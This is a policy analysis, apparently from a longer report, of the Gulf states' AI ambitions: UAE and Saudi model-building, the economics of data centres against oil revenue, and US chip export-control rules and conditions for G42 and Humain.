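Prestige explains much of this. When K2 Horizon came out, the Emirati news site 24 (24.ae) credited the whole country in its headline, *"K2 Horizon".. الإمارات تطلق أضخم حزمة نماذج AI مفتوحة بالكامل في العالم* (2026), which says that the Emirates launched the world's largest set of fully open AI models. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) made a similar claim in English in The National.

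The words "fully open" matter in those headlines. MBZUAI's own comparison includes a model with 975 billion parameters, but its makers didn't publish everything that went into it. *Jais 3* similarly describes the largest open "Arabic-centric" model. Both claims may well be true, but they also suggest that the developers looked for categories in which a small country can come first.

One would expect a project meant to make citizens proud to include publicity in Arabic and models with national names, and Falcon-Emirati fits especially well. The models are also useful whatever the rulers' motives were, since Jais can help an Arabic speaker with a form or a spreadsheet.

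The models are also open because professors want to publish. Xing's colleagues were already releasing models with their data and code before the new institute existed. A ruler who hires academics and leaves them alone will get open models, so not every licence is the ruler's decision.

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats AI sovereignty as a weighted sum of four things a government can buy: control over data, computing, models and values. It infers from large public spending on Arabic models that the UAE and Saudi Arabia give sovereignty a high weight.

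Their own equations don't allow this step. In their model, a government spends on models until the last dollar brings in just as much benefit as it would elsewhere:

α × w × a × e^(−ax) = μ.

In this model, x is spending on models, w is the weight the government puts on controlling them, and α is the weight it puts on sovereignty in general. The term a measures how much control each dollar buys, and μ measures how scarce public money is. Solving for spending gives x = ln(αwa/μ) / a. Spending rises when the government cares more about control or when money is more plentiful. Abu Dhabi is rich enough to pay for several families of models even if it cares about them only moderately. The share of the AI budget that goes to models, which is tiny, is a better guide to how much the government cares about them than the amount it spends.

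### What a bid for the frontier would look like

A ruler who wanted independent frontier models would need to do several things that outsiders could notice.

| Sign of a serious bid | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations or more | The largest known runs are near 5 × 10²⁴ |
| A very large block of chips kept for training | OpenAI is to use Stargate UAE; MBZUAI's chips also serve other work |
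| Months of training by trial and error on hard tasks | 4.7 days for K2 Horizon 375B |
| One national team | TII and MBZUAI still work separately |
| The best model kept private | MBZUAI gives its best known model away |
| Training examples that don't come from competitors | DeepSeek and Kimi models supplied most of those for the last stage |

None of the signs is fully present. The last two are weaker than the others, because Chinese companies have given away very strong models and American companies may also learn from competitors. The first two are hard to fake or hide. A secret training run of that size would occupy tens of thousands of American chips for months, in data centres where American suppliers and officials have been asking for more information about users.

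Some evidence does point towards greater independence. MBZUAI replaced Qwen with its own base model, wrote its own training software and learned to keep a large training run going through repeated failures. Those skills would carry over to a bigger project. Most plausibly, Abu Dhabi is spending a relatively small amount to keep open the option of building a frontier model later, while relying for now on OpenAI, as a customer and a shareholder, for frontier capability. Saudi Arabia has invested less in this option. ALLaM is smaller, and Humain's plans put far more weight on renting out computers.

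The option could become valuable quickly. Under the draft agreement that Reuters described in 2025, G42's share would be 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. Even if they were no faster than the older H200, that many chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five months. If G42 leases a large part of its share to American tenants, as it is doing with Stargate UAE, the rulers still prefer rental income to a model of their own. Giving the chips to MBZUAI or TII for half a year would show that they had changed their minds.

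## Whether computing can replace oil income

Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have put far more money into data centres they can rent out than into AI models of their own. Whether this makes them less reliant on oil depends on how much rent the data centres earn and how much of it the owners keep.

### What a landlord can charge

The simplest business is to lease a building with power and cooling to a tenant who brings the chips. In November 2026, the American developer Applied Digital signed an 18-year lease for 150 megawatts, worth about $5.4 billion, according to *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* (Faisal, 2026). That comes to $2 billion a year per gigawatt, which is relatively high. Reuters put an earlier Applied Digital lease at about $5 billion for 200 megawatts over 15 years, or about $1.7 billion a year per gigawatt. A ten-year lease in Texas works out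 at the same rate.

A data centre owner who also buys the chips can charge several times as much as one who leases out only the building. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. This income can be less secure than a building lease. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, rents computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus quoted in Willison (2026).

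Selling finished AI services brings in the most revenue. Humain and Together AI, a San Francisco company that runs open models for other businesses, expect more than $5 billion in the first year from a planned 250-megawatt Saudi centre, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI*. That would be $20 billion per gigawatt. Techstrong IT reports that the project will use 120,000 chips, so each one would have to earn about $4.75 for every hour of the year. The $5 billion is gross revenue, before the costs of chips, electricity and staff. Aramco's venture arm led Together AI's $800 million funding round in July 2026, according to Middle East AI News, so the Saudi state has again invested in its own customer.

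Much of the extra money goes back to the United States, because an owner of chips has to keep buying new ones from Nvidia or AMD, while a landlord who leases out only the building pays local contractors and keeps most of a fairly small rent. Nvidia has also introduced a scheme in which it helps cloud companies get credit and takes a share of their revenue on top of the price of the chips. The scheme isn't specific to the Gulf, but a Gulf company that joined it would keep even less of the money.

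### One gigawatt, worked through

Published estimates of what a gigawatt of data center capacity costs range from about $10 billion to $60 billion, mainly because they include different things. Alvarez & Marsal's *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* (2026) uses $11 billion to $14 billion for the building, cooling and electrical plant, excluding computers. With computers included, the research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion and Nvidia $50 billion to $60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, puts a gigawatt data center with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips at $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

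These estimates are closer than they seem. Foxconn's total includes 3,557 racks of computers at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion, which leaves around $15 billion for everything else. Bernstein's figures also leave about $15 billion, so the building costs about the same in both estimates and the newer chips account for the difference.

The table compares leasing out only the building with leasing out the chips as well. It rests on these assumptions:

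- A Gulf owner can charge American rents and fill every megawatt.
- The building costs $12.5 billion and lasts 20 years.
- The chips cost $32 billion and last five years.
- Electricity costs 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The computers draw 71 per cent of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other equipment add half as much again.

| One gigawatt | Building and power only | Chips as well |
|---|---|---|
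| Cost to build | $12.5bn | $45bn |
| Yearly rent | $2.0bn | $13.3bn |
| Yearly wear on the building | $0.6bn | $0.6bn |
| Yearly wear on the chips | none | $6.5bn |
| Yearly electricity | tenant pays | $0.5bn |
| Left for interest, upkeep, staff and profit | $1.4bn | $5.7bn |

Interest at 6 per cent on the whole $45 billion would take $2.7 billion of the $5.7 billion in the first year. The result also depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If they last three years instead of five, the owner is left with $1.4 billion, the same as a landlord who bought no chips.

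Epoch AI reaches a similar result with a different method. In its model of a one-gigawatt data center in the United States, all costs, including a normal return on capital, total about $8.5 billion a year. If the computers last only three years, costs rise to $13 billion, which would use up all of a rent like Oracle's.

### Set beside Saudi oil revenue

In September 2026 Humain was still planning 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, Hancock reported, but the press release on Aramco's purchase of its stake gives a target of 3 gigawatts. If Humain built all 3 on time and found tenants, it would have about $4 billion a year left from leasing the buildings, or $17 billion if it also owned the chips. Those sums equal about 3 and 11 per cent of the Saudi treasury's 2025 oil revenue, which was roughly $160 billion. With 1.9 gigawatts, the shares would be about 2 and 7 per cent. Even $17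 billion would cover only about a quarter of the 2026 budget deficit, and the treasury would receive the money only if Humain's owners passed it on.

To match its oil revenue, Saudi Arabia would need about 28 gigawatts of AI computing, including the chips, at a cost of around $1.3 trillion. Alexander cites an estimate that the United States had about 15 gigawatts at the start of 2026, three-quarters of the world's total. Saudi Arabia would therefore need more than the whole world had then.

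Computing could matter more to the UAE than to Saudi Arabia because the UAE has so few citizens, although it needs new income less. One gigawatt with chips would leave about $5,000 a year per Emirati, while all 3 Saudi gigawatts would leave less than $900 per Saudi. G42's private shareholders would take some of the Emirati money, but not enough to close the gap.

Official statistics will probably make the shift away from oil look bigger than it is. Gross domestic product doesn't subtract wear on equipment, so nearly all of the $13 billion in rent from a gigawatt of chips would count as non-oil output, even though about half of it would only pay to replace imported hardware. Saudi Arabia could report a record non-oil share of GDP while its treasury gained little.

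Data centres employ few people once they open. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that a 60-megawatt Texas project will employ about 300 people during construction and 24 permanently. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would need 1,200 permanent staff, and very large sites may need fewer people per megawatt. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, claims more than 1,150 jobs for each new facility, but that figure includes construction workers (Dayanand, *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity*).

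More jobs could come from companies that move in to be near the computers. Semafor reported that Luma AI, an American maker of video software, had opened a regional headquarters in Saudi Arabia and planned to start using computers there within weeks. Humain had just led Luma's $900 million funding round.

### What the Gulf can offer a tenant

Electricity would cost about $590 million a year in Epoch AI's model of an American AI site, only 7 per cent of total costs. Gulf electricity is cheaper, but the heat means sites need more of it for cooling, which offsets part of the saving. The difference shows up in power usage effectiveness, the electricity a site uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Epoch AI assumes 1.14 for the American site, while the *AI DC Calculator Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an online planning tool, uses 1.5 for a Saudi one, which therefore needs about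 a third more electricity to do the same work. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.3 cents in the American model, the Saudi site would save $125 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of total costs. At 3 cents it would save about $310 million.

Solar power looks cheaper still. Alexander reports that a Saudi solar plant won its contract in 2025 at 1.1 cents a kilowatt-hour, but that price covers power only while the sun shines. The Abu Dhabi energy company Masdar is building 5.2 gigawatts of panels and a 19-gigawatt-hour battery to supply a steady gigawatt. Computers and cooling that together draw one gigawatt would use that entire supply.

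Water should be manageable. The Saudi calculator assumes that an air-cooled centre uses 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour its computers consume. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would use 11 billion litres a year, while liquid cooling would need less than a tenth as much. Desalinating even the larger amount from seawater, at 4 kilowatt-hours a cubic metre, would add only about half a per cent to the site's electricity use.

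Saudi land is also cheap. PwC's *Unlocking the data centre opportunity in the Middle East* puts industrial land there at $10 to $50 a square metre, compared with $150 to $600 in American hubs such as Northern Virginia. If a gigawatt site used as much land per megawatt as the Texas project, building in Saudi Arabia rather than in one of those hubs would bring a one-time saving of $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion, though a tenant could also find cheap land in Texas.

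Fast permits are probably worth the most. Alexander notes that local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of American data centres, while Gulf governments face no such opposition. Opening a year early earns a landlord an extra $2 billion per gigawatt, which is more than ten years of savings from buying electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. But data centres also need grid connections, which Alvarez & Marsal call the binding constraint in Saudi Arabia. The Texas developer expects to finish its site in less than eight months.

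The Gulf monarchies attract skilled staff more easily than one might expect. Alexander cites Boston Consulting Group figures showing that the UAE drew 6 per cent of 208,000 international moves by AI specialists and Saudi Arabia about 3 per cent. Foreign specialists make the projects possible, but they take part of their pay with them when they leave.

None of this gives the Gulf anything like its advantage in oil. Aramco spends a few dollars to lift a barrel that sells for many times as much, and competitors without the same geology can't match that. Anyone with chips and a grid connection can build a data centre, and rents are high today because both are scarce. If the shortage eased, competition would push rents down towards costs, leaving Gulf owners with an ordinary return plus whatever they saved on electricity and land.

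*The gigawatt bubble*, by PwC's own strategy consultancy, Strategy&, warns that data centres could be overbuilt as fibre-optic networks were in the dotcom boom. The biggest tenants are also stretching their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending at five large American technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But a company that signs an 18-year lease evidently doesn't expect a glut soon.

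### Another buyer for oil and gas

Saudi Arabia still burns oil in some of its power stations, so electricity costs the state more than it appears to. A one-gigawatt data centre running on oil-fired power would use about 43,000 barrels a day. At $70 a barrel, the kingdom could have exported that oil for $1.1 billion a year, more than half of what the building earns in rent. The tenant would pay less than half a billion dollars a year for the electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Running the data centre on gas doesn't avoid this cost if the same gas could have replaced oil in another power station.

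Humain's 6.6-gigawatt plan for 2034 would use one and a half times as much electricity as all of Denmark, according to an expert quoted by Middle East Eye. Alexander counts this demand as a benefit because it supports the market for Gulf energy. That's fair, but it means gas-fired computing adds to demand for hydrocarbons rather than replacing them. Abu Dhabi has a better claim to be moving away from them, since it can also draw on the 5.6-gigawatt Barakah nuclear plant and Masdar's solar farm.

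Gas-fired computing does diversify income in one way. Electricity makes up only about 4 per cent of the rent on a gigawatt of chips, so the rent wouldn't fall just because oil prices did. Even a few billion dollars would help the Saudi budget in a bad year for oil. But if the state sells the electricity for less than it could earn from the fuel, part of the data centre's profit is fuel revenue the state has given up. Giving foreign tenants cheap power could also be awkward while the 2027 budget cuts utility subsidies for Saudis.

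### Growth forecasts and the money to build

Independent forecasters expect far less data-centre capacity than Humain does. S&P Global counted 222 megawatts in Saudi data centres in early 2025 and expected another 760 by 2030. Alvarez & Marsal starts from a higher count, 410 megawatts, and also forecasts about one gigawatt for the whole kingdom, including ordinary cloud computing. If they are right, Saudi Arabia will have about half the capacity Humain alone had earlier targeted for 2030 and a third of its current target, and income from computing will be correspondingly lower.

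The forecasts aren't very reliable either. An official count for early 2026 was more than twice S&P Global's figure from a year earlier, though the two may not measure the same thing. Strategy& warned against hype but still expected a gigawatt of Stargate UAE to start up in 2026, when OpenAI had promised only 200 megawatts.

Alvarez & Marsal estimates that expanding Saudi data centers by 2030 would cost up to $42 billion, excluding the computers. At Foxconn's prices, chips for 3 gigawatts of capacity would add about $97 billion. Even without the chips, developers would have to borrow $14 billion to $32 billion, while other Vision 2030 projects worth $100 billion to $150 billion compete for the same lenders.

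Banks want a reliable tenant signed up for 60 to 80 per cent of a data centre before they lend on good terms. The developer DataVolt signed Humain, a state company, for 36 megawatts of its 44-megawatt site in Riyadh, and was close to borrowing most of the cost. The banks would therefore be relying on a state company to pay the rent.

The Saudi government has less to spend. Xinhua reports that total spending will fall from about 1.436 trillion riyals in 2026 to 1.39 trillion in 2027, while military spending rises by 9 billion. *沙特2027年预算出炉* (刘, 2026) puts the 2027 budget for capital projects at 178 billion riyals, or about $47 billion, which is the price of one gigawatt of data centre capacity by Foxconn's estimate. The PIF invests outside this budget, but it too wants to put less money into its companies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a new phase of Vision 2030 in which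 returns matter more than the size of projects.

Neom, the planned city on the Red Sea, shows how long the crown prince may keep paying for something the market doesn't want. Its centrepiece was to be The Line, a building 170 kilometres long. According to *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), the estimated cost reached $1 trillion even after planners reduced the project. The state continued although private investors mostly stayed away. Kalra and colleagues conclude that analysts who look only at market signals will underestimate what Gulf governments can build.

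Neom is also evidence that such governments eventually run into limits. In its 2024 accounts, the PIF cut the value of its giant projects, including Neom, by about $8 billion. A data-centre programme should be easier to control, because a developer can add 100 megawatts at a time and stop when demand from tenants stops. The data centre at Oxagon may be one of the more practical uses for Neom's site.

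### Using AI instead of hosting it

The most optimistic case for Gulf AI rests mainly on growth in the wider non-oil economy, rather than on renting out computers. Alexander cites the IMF's managing director, who said that AI could raise non-oil GDP in the Gulf monarchies by up to 2.8 per cent. In Saudi Arabia that would be about $23 billion a year, more than Humain would have left from 3 gigawatts of chips. But most of it would go to companies and households. Saudi taxes equal about 13 per cent of non-oil GDP, so at that rate the treasury would gain around $3 billion a year.

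Aramco says that AI was worth $1.8 billion to it in 2024, which is more than a landlord would make in profit from leasing out a gigawatt of data center capacity. The figure is Aramco's own, and the gain makes oil more profitable, which works against diversification.

Alexander also argues that the Gulf could use automation to rely less on low-skilled foreign workers. Migrants hold between 78 and 99 per cent of private-sector jobs in the countries he compares. If machines did their work, the wages that migrants now send home could stay in the country. A government that has tried for decades to reduce its dependence on foreign labour would find this attractive.

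Current AI is best at work done on a screen, but many low-skilled migrants lay bricks, drive and clean. Alexander concedes that clerical government jobs, which citizens often hold, are among the most exposed to AI. Robots may eventually take over the manual work, but the Gulf would have to import them too. Some of the money that migrants now send home would instead go to foreign technology companies, and the departing workers would no longer rent flats or buy food locally.

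These gains are still more plausible than replacing oil revenue with rent, and a country can achieve them without owning data centres. But it needs access to good models, which for now means staying on good terms with Washington or using Chinese models.

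## What Washington demands in return for chips

Until the summer of 2023, Gulf companies could buy Nvidia's best chips about as freely as European companies could. Then US officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to some customers in the Middle East, according to a company filing quoted in Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips*. Washington has since offered access to the chips again in stages, asking for more each time. It first wanted Abu Dhabi to change suppliers, then to accept American operators and let American officials see who uses its data centres, and now it wants G42 itself to become American.

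### The licence requirement of 2023

In October 2023 BIS turned the requirement into a general rule. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how strictly it controls exports to them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023), the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, which BIS had created for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, so exports of advanced AI chips to them now needed a licence.

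Another law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, says BIS chose the additional countries because they posed a higher risk of diversion to China. K&L Gates' *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) adds that BIS had seen Chinese companies using third countries during the first year of its chip controls.

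The requirement also gave Washington something to trade. According to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Biden administration reasoned that countries that had not taken sides between the United States and China would accept conditions in return for American computing power, because China could not offer a comparable package at the same scale.

After G42 removed its Huawei equipment, Microsoft invested in the company in 2024 and gained a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A former CIA officer who had investigated G42's links with China later helped Abu Dhabi satisfy Washington's demands, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

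Microsoft received chips before G42 did. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia processors in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. Microsoft counted them in equivalents of the A100, an older chip, so the actual number of chips was smaller.

### The Diffusion Rule and its end

A week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, BIS announced a worldwide system for rationing chips, the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies could buy without a licence. For most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached a fixed allocation, and then refuse them. The allocation through 2027 equalled about 50,000 H100s.

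Companies could also apply for special authorisations that did not count against the national allocation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the largest American companies had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of close allies. Authorised companies also had to meet security standards. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists checks on owners, staff and suppliers, and the strictest data-security level for American government cloud services.

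Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would have been very hard to build under that rule.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, while Donald Trump was in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

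Dropping the rule removed a low limit on Gulf purchases but gave Trump's officials more power over each one. Under the Biden system, Abu Dhabi could have expected approval for anything below its allocation. Without an allocation, it had to negotiate for every large shipment.

### The framework of May 2025

Two days later Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus and a bilateral technology agreement. The published text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only a few paragraphs long. The United States promised to "facilitate" cooperation, including the first gigawatt of the campus. The UAE agreed to meet American security standards, and both governments agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. A working group was to start within 30 days.

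It doesn't specify a number of chips, and the figure of 500,000 a year comes from Reuters' sources. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* described a draft that would run at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030, for a total of between 1.5 million and 3 million chips. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. The negotiators had put off defining an advanced chip and setting the security requirements, and one source said that opposition was growing inside the American government. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called the 500,000 a guaranteed quota, which was too strong because the draft could still change.

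Under Biden's 7 per cent limit, the American companies would have needed about 5.7 million controlled chips worldwide to keep a single year's share (400,000 chips) in the UAE.

Howard Lutnick, the U.S. commerce secretary, said in his department's announcement that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Washington and Abu Dhabi also agreed to tighten checks on customers' identities. Abu Dhabi accepted these terms in return for a promise of chips, with no public commitment on how many or when.

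### The first licences

The first licences under the framework came in the autumn. They followed an Emirati commitment to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States, TechInformed reported. None of the chips were for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

G42 had to wait until 19 November 2025, six months after the campus ceremony, for approval to buy chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Soliman, in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), called this modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips that a gigawatt of computing requires. The table uses his rate to estimate how many chips each data-centre plan would need.

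| Plan | Chips | Share that 35,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| One year of the draft UAE deal | 500,000 | 7% |
| G42's part of that year | 100,000 | 35% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | about 500,000 | 7% |
| Whole Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | about 2.5 million | 1.4% |
| Humain's three-year Nvidia plan | 600,000 | 6% |
| Humain's target for 2030, 3 GW | about 1.5 million | 2.3% |

The shares may be twice as large, because Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a board with two AI processors. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that the licence covered the chips needed for the campus's 200-megawatt first phase. At the 3.1 kilowatts per chip in Humain's latest Nvidia order, 35,000 processors would use about 109 megawatts and 70,000 would use 217. The higher count therefore fits the first phase better, but the licence would still cover less than 3 per cent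 of what the whole campus needs. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated for G42, told Semafor that the campus would "require a lot more".

The same licences look generous compared with Biden's limits. One of the newest Blackwell processors counts as nearly four H100s under the measure of processing power that BIS used for its allocations. Even on the lower count, 35,000 of them would have been more than two and a half times the old national allocation.

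Delivery took almost another six months. On 8 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He didn't say how many chips it contained. By then a year had passed since Abu Dhabi agreed to the framework. Soliman had already warned that slow deliveries reduce the return on hardware that newer models soon outperform.

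### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE into A:5, the country group with the best access to licence exceptions, and removed it from D:4, the group for missile concerns, and from a group for chemical and biological concerns. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in the war with Iran, and said the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data-centre building with investment in the United States.

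Moving the UAE to Country Group A:5 would normally have freed every buyer in the country from the chip licence requirement, which BIS applies only to countries in the D groups that are not in A:5 or A:6. BIS prevented this by adding the UAE to the requirement by name. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, allows chips to go there without a licence only if BIS has approved both the final recipient and every end user. A new list, Supplement No. 8, contains the approved names.

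| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | — |
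| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | No, but they can apply to join the list | No | — |

Strategic Trade Authorization is a licence exception for other sensitive goods, such as some military items, satellites and thermal cameras for guarding data centres. G42 can't use it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues call the rule change a meaningful liberalisation in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, but note that it benefits only approved entities.

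Which buyers are named matters more than the country's new status. Eight American companies and the Emirati state can buy chips indefinitely, while the two Emirati companies can buy them for nine months. BIS made no general exception for Emirati universities, so MBZUAI would still need a licence if BIS regards it as a grantee of Abu Dhabi's government rather than a government agency.

The rule also gives the decision to the commerce secretary, who has 30 days to rule on a request to join the list after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which normally reviews chip licences, has no stated role. According to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025), some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 would separate completely from China. Leaving the department out makes approval easier for a Gulf ruler who has good relations with the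 White House.

An administration or its successor can quickly withdraw what was granted this way. BIS issued the rule without public consultation, which the law does not require for export controls, and it could remove a name in the same way.

### Becoming an American company

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval. That deadline is 270 days after the rule took effect, although Egan and colleagues give it as 10 April. The binding text provides only that the two companies' authorisation expires on 6 April unless BIS issues a notice, and doesn't mention nationality. Becoming U.S. companies therefore wouldn't automatically extend their approval, and BIS could extend it even if they stayed Emirati.

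BIS also did not define "US company," as Morgan Lewis points out. Registering G42 in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might require a headquarters in the United States, a majority of American shareholders, or an American parent with real control. Tahnoon bin Zayed could keep running G42 if it only changed its place of registration, but an American majority owner could replace him as chairman.

Little has been made public about G42's talks on a sale. On 3 September Al Bayan, citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with possible investors about raising billions of dollars. A day later Bloomberg reported on a possible American majority stake. According to TNW, another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks. By early December, with four months left, it had not announced a buyer or a new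 structure.

Even American companies need export permission to send chips to Abu Dhabi, so TNW overstates what a sale would achieve when it argues that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right". The eight companies have that permission because BIS put them on the list. American ownership would probably make G42's place on the list much safer, but not permanent.

The deadline threatens G42's profits more than it threatens the campus. If G42's approval lapsed, OpenAI or Oracle could still import chips for Stargate UAE and lease the buildings from G42. By the earlier estimates, G42 would make about a quarter as much per gigawatt from leasing only the buildings as from owning the chips too, before interest, upkeep and staff costs. Most of the gains from computing would go to American companies.

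The rule sets no limit on quantity, so G42 could try to buy several years' supply before April. But it would need buildings and power to run the chips, which makes the nine months less valuable than unlimited purchasing might suggest. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 65,000 chips if each drew as much power as those in Humain's order, and chips stored for later phases would lose value before they generated any revenue.

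Whether the family would accept the condition also depends on why it wants an AI company. If Tahnoon wants income, a minority stake in a larger, securely supplied G42 could suit him well. Selling control would be much harder to accept if he values the company as a national symbol or as his own power base. It seems he would prefer a new American company to buy the chips while he kept G42, because he would not have to decide whether to sell control, but this would give Washington less.

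### Why Saudi Arabia has no such list

Saudi Arabia is still in Group D:4, so advanced chips sent there need a licence whoever buys them. This puts the kingdom at a disadvantage even with American tenants. xAI can send chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence, but would need one for the 500-megawatt centre it plans with Humain.

BIS justified the UAE's promotion on grounds that Saudi Arabia can only partly match. One is that the UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, when only India shared that status. Trump named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally in November 2025, but Morgan Lewis notes that that is a different status. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and wartime help.

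Abu Dhabi had also spent longer dealing with Washington's concerns about China. In 2025 Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* contrasted Emirati reliance on American chips with Riyadh's warmer relations with Chinese companies, including a plan for the computer maker Lenovo to build servers in the kingdom. That November, G42 (2025) claimed that the UAE was the only country in the region to have built on such a scale in line with American rules. G42 has an interest in saying so, but BIS's later decision suggests that American officials also saw a difference.

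Riyadh is working towards similar treatment. It signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025 and accepted security and reporting conditions for Humain's chips. It is also bringing in American tenants, whose plans now depend on Saudi licences and who therefore have a reason to lobby for the kingdom.

Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to become the template for other Gulf states. If it does, Humain would have trouble meeting the terms. BIS excluded state-owned companies from its approval of the UAE's government, so Humain, which is state-owned, would need its own place on a Saudi list. If BIS also asked Humain to become an American company, that would be a far bigger concession from the crown prince than from Tahnoon, whose company already has American shareholders.

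### What the public knows about the conditions

In November 2025 the Commerce Department said only that G42 and Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies. Most of the detail since then has come from the Emirati side.

The UAE Embassy describes a 2024 agreement, linked to Microsoft's investment, that sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. G42 says its own security rules, called the Regulated Technology Environment, follow Commerce Department guidelines. UAE Perspectives (2025) adds that these rules involve regular audits, checks by outside firms and oversight by both governments.

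The most unusual measure is the Common Operating Picture, a system G42 is testing to show American partners who uses its chips. The embassy says it tracks every job on a cluster cryptographically, down to the token. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, praised the system at a congressional hearing in February 2026. He suggested that other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that the UAE joined in January, might adopt it. He also called it voluntary. If it is, G42 may be able to switch it off without breaking a licence, unless BIS has made it an unpublished licence condition.

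A record of every token would show how much computing each account used, but it might not show that an account belonged to a Chinese company using a front in a third country. Finding that out requires checking who owns the customer, and the public descriptions contain little about those checks.

Several other things remain unpublished:

- how often the companies report, and what they must include;
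- whether American inspectors can enter a site without warning;
- which customers G42 has to refuse;
- what breach would cost a company its chips.

Soliman wants BIS to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and developers can invest with more confidence. BIS has good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of a site's defences would help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to reporting schedules or penalties. Unless those are published, outsiders can't tell whether Washington obtained strict controls or mostly Emirati assurances.

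### The case against the sales, and for them

Critics still worry mainly that chips will be diverted to China. Fortune reported in May 2025 that John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, had demanded "verifiable guardrails" before any deal. After the July rule, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) summarised critics' concern that Abu Dhabi's computing power could end up rented to Beijing.

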